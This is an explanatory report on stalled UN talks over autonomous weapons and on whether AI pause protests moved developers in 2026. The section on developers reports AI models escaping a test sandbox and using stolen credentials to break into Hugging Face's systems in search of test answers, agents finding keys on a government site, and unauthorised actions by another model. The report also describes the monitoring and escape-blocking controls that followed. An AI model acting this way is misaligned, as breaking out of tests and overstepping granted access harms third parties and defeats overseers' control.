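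The resolutions passed easily, in part because they asked for little. The United States voted for the first, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), while Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against it, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). The United States also voted for the second, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). But Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the second resolution contained no mandate for negotiations because a few states, especially the United States, had vigorously opposed one. It did provide for consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025.

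In 2025 the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi in voting no. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new American administration and rising international tension. In the October 2026 committee vote, the same countries except Burundi voted no, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

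Meanwhile the group of experts had a new three-year task to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Support for turning the elements into a treaty text grew quickly near the end. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states backing negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128).

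Campaigners also cite larger totals, which measure weaker commitments. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument, but many had not said they were ready to start negotiating on this draft in this forum. The 163 votes in October 2026 were for negotiating "an instrument", which could also mean a voluntary code.

The experts finished their text early on 5 September 2026. Before that session, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in guarding the law of war, had told the group in a working paper that the draft was "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. Russia, the United States and others then cut parts of it. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. It covers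 only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law, so it leaves out human rights law, which governs matters such as policing.

### Does the law of war already cover these weapons?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, The Irish Times (2026) reported. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Using a weapon that cannot meet that standard is already illegal, and banning one that can would deprive an army of a lawful weapon. Most governments at the November conference answered that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

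Much of the disagreement is about whether the law itself requires human control. The ICRC, Austria and Pakistan think it does, implicitly. The United States accepts that control and judgment are useful ways to comply with the law but denies that they are legal requirements. If a drone searched a valley for an hour, an American lawyer might ask only whether the commander reasonably expected the attack to spare civilians, while an Austrian lawyer would also ask whether anybody could have called the drone off when a school bus drove in.

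States dispute even the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it determines which weapons a treaty would cover. India, Japan and Singapore want it to include only systems that identify, select and engage targets, and warn that looser wording would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Britain and others regard identification as part of selection and fear that listing it separately would leave some weapons out. States have also argued at length over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping. Most states thought the word could exempt weapons that only wound people or destroy buildings.

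The argument that existing law is sufficient is weaker because the states making it have a stake in the answer. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says American strategy since 2025 has been to dominate autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Russia has argued within the convention that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither position is absurd, but both governments would probably oppose a treaty even if they agreed that the law had a gap.

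### The November 2026 conference

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the issue at the conference, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year deadline.

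Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates met informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots was announcing that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST described the 98 as states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

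The best account of the last two days is by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for the treaty. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so he relied partly on what delegates told him. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it shrank:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
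| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The majority conceded each change to get Russia and the United States to agree. By two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. The chair announced the deal at 4:30 a.m.

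Under the final decision, the group of experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group finishes drafting it, and that decision also requires consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block a binding outcome in 2028, as they did in 2026.

The new task goes slightly further than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts were to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to write the instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the result but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called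 it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description is more accurate when judged by the aim that 70 parties had endorsed in September, since the decision provides for neither negotiations nor a commitment to binding rules.

Russia did most of the visible blocking. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. None of Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany had opposed the General Assembly's 2025 resolution or abstained on it. If Russia had given way, one of the others might well have objected instead, though it would have had to do so openly.

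The states that wanted a treaty chose a weak agreement over none. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving without an agreement, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. "(No deal) would be terrible for the world," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Løvold said in the same report that the draft seemed "designed to keep talks trapped" in the consensus process for years.

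### The landmine model

Campaigners have twice won a treaty by leaving this forum. In 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines without banning them, and Canada invited every government that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. States signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the convention's 2006 review conference failed to start negotiations on them. By the end of 2008 a ban was open for signature in Oslo. In both cases the governments that took part had largely accepted the aim beforehand, and opponents had no veto.

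The General Assembly offers another route to a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within a week. Regional groups of states in Latin America and Africa have begun to call for rules on autonomous weapons, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*.

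Supporters of an outside treaty argue that it could influence even countries that refuse to join. The United States never signed the ban on cluster munitions, but the American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because political opposition had made it hard to get approval for sales abroad. A treaty would also bind suppliers in member states. Germany, one of the 42 states that asked for negotiations in 2025, is home to Helsing, which makes AI-guided strike drones.

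The obvious reason is that the main military powers, which include most of the countries that make these weapons, would stay out of a treaty. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster-munitions treaty. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, described limits on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. A treaty that only one side signed would leave that side exposed to the other's weapons.

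Swissinfo notes that several countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced their withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. All but Finland had also abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, as had Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Countries that expect to fight Russia are reluctant to give up weapons that Russia will keep.

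Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but the same drone may need an operator's approval for each strike before a software update and none after it. Armies had come to regard anti-personnel mines as fairly dispensable, whereas they expect autonomy to matter more and more, especially where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Campaigners against mines could also show thousands of amputees a year, while victims of autonomous weapons may never learn whether a person or a program chose them as targets.

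Still, these objections cast more doubt on whether an outside treaty would stop the arms race than on whether it is worth having. Twelve years of consensus talks have not bound the major powers either. A treaty among willing states would at least bind its members, and campaigners could then press other states to join an existing treaty.

The convention also allows negotiations to begin without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then consults all the parties, and if a majority (65) agrees, he must call a negotiating conference open to every state. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September would be enough, provided they held their position when Russia and the United States objected. Adopting the protocol might be harder. The conference must do that in the same manner as states adopted the convention in 1980, which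 was by consensus, so an opponent could still claim a veto at that stage.

Most governments have so far preferred to stay in the convention because the major powers take part in it. Bruun and colleagues observed that during the experts' three-year mandate, states became cautious in other forums too, because they were waiting for its result. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 could easily have the same effect. Stop Killer Robots had already said in its August 2026 paper that the choice of forum mattered less than starting, and that if a majority of states was blocked, it should go ahead without the others.

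### What the campaign counts as gains

Stop Killer Robots argues that the years of talks have produced a shared view of the problem and a text on which states could build a treaty. There is some truth in this, since most governments now accept the two-tier structure and the September report contains a working description of autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch says the report also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. If that reading is right, the United States has accepted a formula close to one it was resisting in 2025.

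The campaign's contribution to this is hard to judge. The coalition has publicly tracked each government's position and lobbied at Geneva and New York throughout. But the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and the Pope have also called for binding rules, and a foreign minister is more likely to listen to the ICRC than to a coalition of activists. The two-tier idea is also partly the ICRC's, and the campaign moved towards it after first demanding a complete ban, so the match between the campaign's current demands and what most states support is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks.

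The campaign has public support but lacks the power to make governments agree to a treaty. In an October 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also campaigns for the treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. But saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and few voters anywhere choose a government on this issue. Hollywood's writers could put pressure on the studios by going on strike, whereas the campaign has nothing to withhold that Russia or the United States needs.

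All these gains are statements or written texts, the two weakest kinds of result. Meanwhile, forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times. Activists told the Associated Press that drones that can strike targets on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet in wide use. Nothing suggests that the talks have slowed the spread of these weapons.

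### What companies and researchers promised

The campaign also sought support from the people who could build these weapons. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that makes unmanned vehicles, promised in August 2014 not to manufacture killer robots and endorsed the campaign. It said it was putting its ethics ahead of potential revenue. It kept its military customers and went on making unarmed machines for them.

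In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and thousands of AI researchers signed it. Two years later 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, asked the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to act. In 2018 the institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations signed it, including Google DeepMind.

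No well-known signatory appears to have announced that it cancelled a contract to keep the 2018 pledge. Most signatories were universities, scientific societies and civilian software firms with no weapons business to lose, and the big arms manufacturers did not sign. The pledge has no inspection system or penalties. A company can also keep to it while selling image recognition to a military, even if someone else builds that technology into a weapon. Google dropped its own published ban on weapons work in 2025, and the limits behind Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon were ones the company had set independently of the pledge.

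A threat aimed at one institution had a clearer effect. In early 2018 KAIST, a South Korean technical university, opened an AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit or work with KAIST until its president ruled out autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance so quickly, and in words so close to theirs, that the boycott almost certainly caused it. The researchers called off the boycott within days. But KAIST insisted that it had never planned such weapons, and it kept its partnership with Hanwha.

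Robot makers made the most specific promise, and they had a commercial reason to. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Clearpath, the Chinese company Unitree and three others pledged not to arm their general-purpose walking robots or help others do so. Videos of rifles mounted on robot dogs had been circulating for a year, and the companies wanted to sell such machines to warehouses and building sites. They said they did not object to the technology governments already used to defend themselves. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. Armies can buy robots through dealers, so a manufacturer can keep its promise and still see its robots armed.

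## Did protests for a pause move the AI companies?

Campaigners for a pause want AI developers to stop their main business, training ever more powerful models, until someone can show that the models are safe. They are asking for more than the robot makers gave up in their 2022 pledge, which was a sideline. In 2026 the developers moved some way towards the campaigners' position. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training over the summer, and on 12 September the heads of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace. The protests probably had little to do with the change. The halts followed incidents in which AI agents escaped the limits of their tests, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a pause undesirable.

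### From a six-month halt to "we will stop if the others do"

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No developer stopped. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in a draft of the letter that it was. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

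The signatories wanted all the developers to stop together but did not propose a way to make that happen. A company that stopped first would lose customers and researchers to those that continued. Later campaigners therefore asked for a conditional pause, in which one developer promises to stop building more powerful models if all the other major developers verifiably stop too.

Suppose Anthropic promises to pause if OpenAI, Google and xAI agree to do the same. Until all three agree, Anthropic doesn't have to pause, so its chief executive can make the promise without harming the company. Once all four have made it, they must all pause together. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Michaël Trazzi, who organises the group Stop the AI Race, as saying that once everyone agrees to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

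A chief executive's offer to stop if other companies do may be worthless, because he can safely make it when he expects that one competitor, or a Chinese company, will never agree. The offer also depends on someone being able to check that nobody is training a large model in secret, and on all the companies meaning the same thing by "stop". A ban on large training runs, for instance, might still let a developer's AI agents search for better training methods.

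### Three groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The open letter inspired its name, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She forbids lawbreaking, vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's message.

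Two former PauseAI activists who wanted to use civil disobedience started Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The new group sought a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, and its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. In November 2025, a member of its legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A month later, co-founder Guido Reichstadter went to jail, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI has said it removed both founders that year.

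Stop the AI Race holds lawful marches, but it aims its demand at chief executives rather than legislators. Elmore has focused more on Congress. In April 2026 she travelled to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, work she called "democratic change through democratic means". Elmore and Trazzi disagree about who could make a pause happen. Trazzi's plan needs a handful of companies to make promises and keep them, while Elmore's needs a majority of legislators, who could force every American developer to comply, including any that had refused to promise.

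The groups share members and events. Futurism reported that people from PauseAI and QuitGPT, which promotes a boycott of ChatGPT, joined Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026. Irreplaceable, a broader organisation founded by climate activists and leaders of civil-rights groups and national unions, joined them in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race among the partners.

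### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic did not pause. Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, began a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading developers did the same.

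In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. His answer is fairly close to the strikers' demand, and they may have helped to raise the question. But he gave it four months after the strike, in reply to a journalist, and he had long favoured international cooperation on advanced AI. He also added countries to the condition, which makes it much harder to meet.

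The marches grew during 2026, though estimates vary. In February more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, asking the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* from the Turkish news agency Anadolu. On 21 March Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Futurism counted nearly 200 people and Campbell "dozens". Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, which mostly reflects how small the earlier ones were. About 400 people joined a second San Francisco march on 11 July.

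Turnout did not rise everywhere in the autumn, even though AI was by then constantly in the news. About two dozen people came to a rally outside a software conference in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). On 20 October Irreplaceable organised a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI. The London protests were larger. PauseAI estimated that around 1,000 people attended its rally there on 21 November, its largest yet, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), although Anadolu reported hundreds. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people to Downing Street to demand state controls on AI and data centres.

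### What the developers did meanwhile

| Date | Campaigners | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month halt | No developer halts |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No pause |
| January 2026 | | Hassabis says he would support a pause if everyone joined |
| February 2026 | More than 300 march in London | Anthropic drops its own commitment to pause |
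| 21 March 2026 | Up to 200 march in San Francisco | |
| 4 June 2026 | | Anthropic calls for a way to pause jointly |
| 11 July 2026 | About 400 march in San Francisco | |
| 21 July 2026 | | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked another company |
| 28 July 2026 | | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic and OpenAI endorse it |
| By early September 2026 | | OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some training |
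| 12 September 2026 | | Four chief executives endorse a slower pace |
| 25–26 September 2026 | | OpenAI halts training again |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout in 50 American cities and campuses | |
| 21 November 2026 | Hundreds, or about 1,000, rally in London | |
| 30 November 2026 | | Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable |

Anthropic's first move of 2026 went against what the campaigners wanted. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much looser commitment, to delay development only if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The case for a conditional pause rests on much the same argument,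 but Anthropic used it to justify dropping a promise rather than to make a new one.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The worry is that each generation would design the next faster than people could check it.

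Then two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test answers. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

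A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

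Employees without formal power supplied most of the statement's signatures, but management was closely involved. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, so the employees were pressing Washington with their employers' support.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Others suspected that large developers wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop."

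Sinofsky had a point, because two of the companies did stop some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Neither company appeared to fall behind its competitors as a result. That weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone, though the two companies paused at about the same time, and delaying unreleased models by a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt.

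Both companies used the time to repair the testing methods that had failed. Anthropic paused after its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in two incidents, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It found that the model had continued to believe it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and cut most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted developers to slow down predictably and verifiably, not by "ad hoc decisions".

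Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay proposing a slowdown across the industry. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors and compared it to Cold War caps on missiles, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI took a more expensive step than any statement when it put off its stock-market listing until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

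Two weeks later OpenAI halted training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. In one case they found developer keys on a Department of Education site, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again.

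Amodei was still far from the protesters' position in his second essay, published on 30 November, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the essay's proposals for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

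### Protest against the other explanations

The open letter came years before any developer talked of slowing down, and Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic almost eleven weeks before the company called for a joint, verifiable pause. Axios wrote that AI sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres once led the cause of slowing down, and that founders and chief scientists had increasingly taken it up.

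Only Anthropic's June statement closely matched what campaigners wanted. The protesters had asked for a joint pause that outsiders could verify, and Anthropic said the world should be able to arrange roughly that. The idea may have come from elsewhere, though. The 2023 letter had already asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and by February Anthropic had concluded that it should not stop alone. The summer halts matched the demand poorly. Each lasted weeks, covered some of one company's training and ended when that company was satisfied with its own repairs.

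The reasons the companies gave also point away from the protests. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause. Anthropic blamed its own incidents. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the speed of progress. Companies have an interest in not crediting protesters. But admitting that their agents broke into other people's computers was embarrassing, especially when both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so the admissions are fairly good evidence of their reasons.

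The order of events supports the view that the breach led OpenAI to pause. Campaigners had gone on hunger strike, marched in London and marched twice in San Francisco, but no company had halted for even a day. OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of the breach, and no protest outside its offices had grown enough to explain that. It seems very likely that the breach would have led OpenAI to pause even if nobody had marched, and unlikely that the marches alone would have done so.

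OpenAI's own rules may also have played a part. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause until it has better controls. OpenAI has not said whether the breach crossed that threshold.

Staff opinion probably mattered more than protest, but less than some insiders thought. When Anthropic revealed its pause, Roon, an AI commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether it was a "Pacing the frontier success story". The dates make this doubtful for OpenAI. Condon puts the company's first halt in July, after it disclosed the breach on the 21st. The staff statement appeared on the 28th, so the halt either came first or followed within three days. Nolan puts the halt in August, which leaves more time for the statement to have influenced it. The staff had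 also asked Washington for tools to slow AI later, rather than asking their employers to halt now.

Staff had a clearer part in the September essay. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and within days the developers agreed to slow down. Companies competing for talent have reason to answer their employees, who are hard to replace. Protesters stood outside the companies' offices, and some were former technology workers, so they could have influenced the staff. But none of the signatories whose comments appear at the top of the staff statement credits a protest, and they mostly cite what they have seen AI do in their own work.

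Before the breach, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These sudden, unexplained restrictions gave developers a commercial reason to want clear rules that applied to all of them. After the breach, lawmakers pressed developers to slow down. Trump, however, rejected the chief executives' calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy".

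There is no good comparison group, because campaigners marched on all the largest American developers. Meta is perhaps the most informative case. The London marchers went to its offices, its chief scientist signed the staff statement, and on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta had suffered no breach like OpenAI's. This is only one case, but it fits the view that the incidents moved the companies more than the marches did.

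The most the campaigners can therefore claim is that they kept the idea of a joint, verifiable pause in public discussion for three years, so it was familiar when the developers needed it. That may have made the developers' statements come sooner or sound more like the protesters' own, but it did not stop any training.

### What stood in the way

Violence by people on the edge of the movement was an immediate problem for the lawful groups. On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence and that he had never been a member. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking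 about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Five months earlier, OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned the police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

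The attack on Altman's home took time and attention away from the campaigners' work. When Elmore arrived in Washington for her demonstration, reporters asked her about the firebombing instead. A leader of Stop AI told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought ignoring those who want regulation would feed resentment.

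Weiss-Blatt's argument is hard to dismiss, since a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could find violence reasonable. But it would also count against the developers, whose own leaders warn of catastrophe. The harm to the movement does not seem to have lasted among the people who march, because the San Francisco march in July was about twice the size of the one before the attack. It may have lasted among politicians, who do not announce that they have stopped taking a group's calls. (Research on other movements has asked when militants help moderates and when they hurt them.)

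Competition with China is a deeper obstacle because it is an argument against pausing at all. If American developers stop and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful AI will be Chinese, and campaigners cannot march on Chinese companies as they do on American ones. Trump met Xi Jinping in September and agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead.

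Amodei and some of his critics agree that a race with China makes a slowdown hard, but disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that slowing AI from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little advantage and add a good deal of safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Lifland would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The protesters' case is much stronger if Lifland is right about the time needed.

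The most direct legal obstacle was a lawsuit by chatbot subscribers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that the chief executives made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them. Their lawyer objects to private companies settling AI safety among themselves, but the plaintiffs do not object to regulation or to the companies asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

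The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a few public posts amounted to an agreement. The suit is still awkward for the campaign, because a conditional pause is designed to be an agreement between competitors. A developer that halts on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, does not run this risk. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

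### What similar worries won in state law

While protesters pressed companies for promises, others won laws that address some of the same fears. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a breach. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

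Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires anyone to pause. The bills that came closest to requiring a pause were vetoed or weakened. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar bar on release in the RAISE Act, but the final law dropped it after Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. The two laws mostly require disclosure, which the largest developers could accept because they already published their own safety policies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

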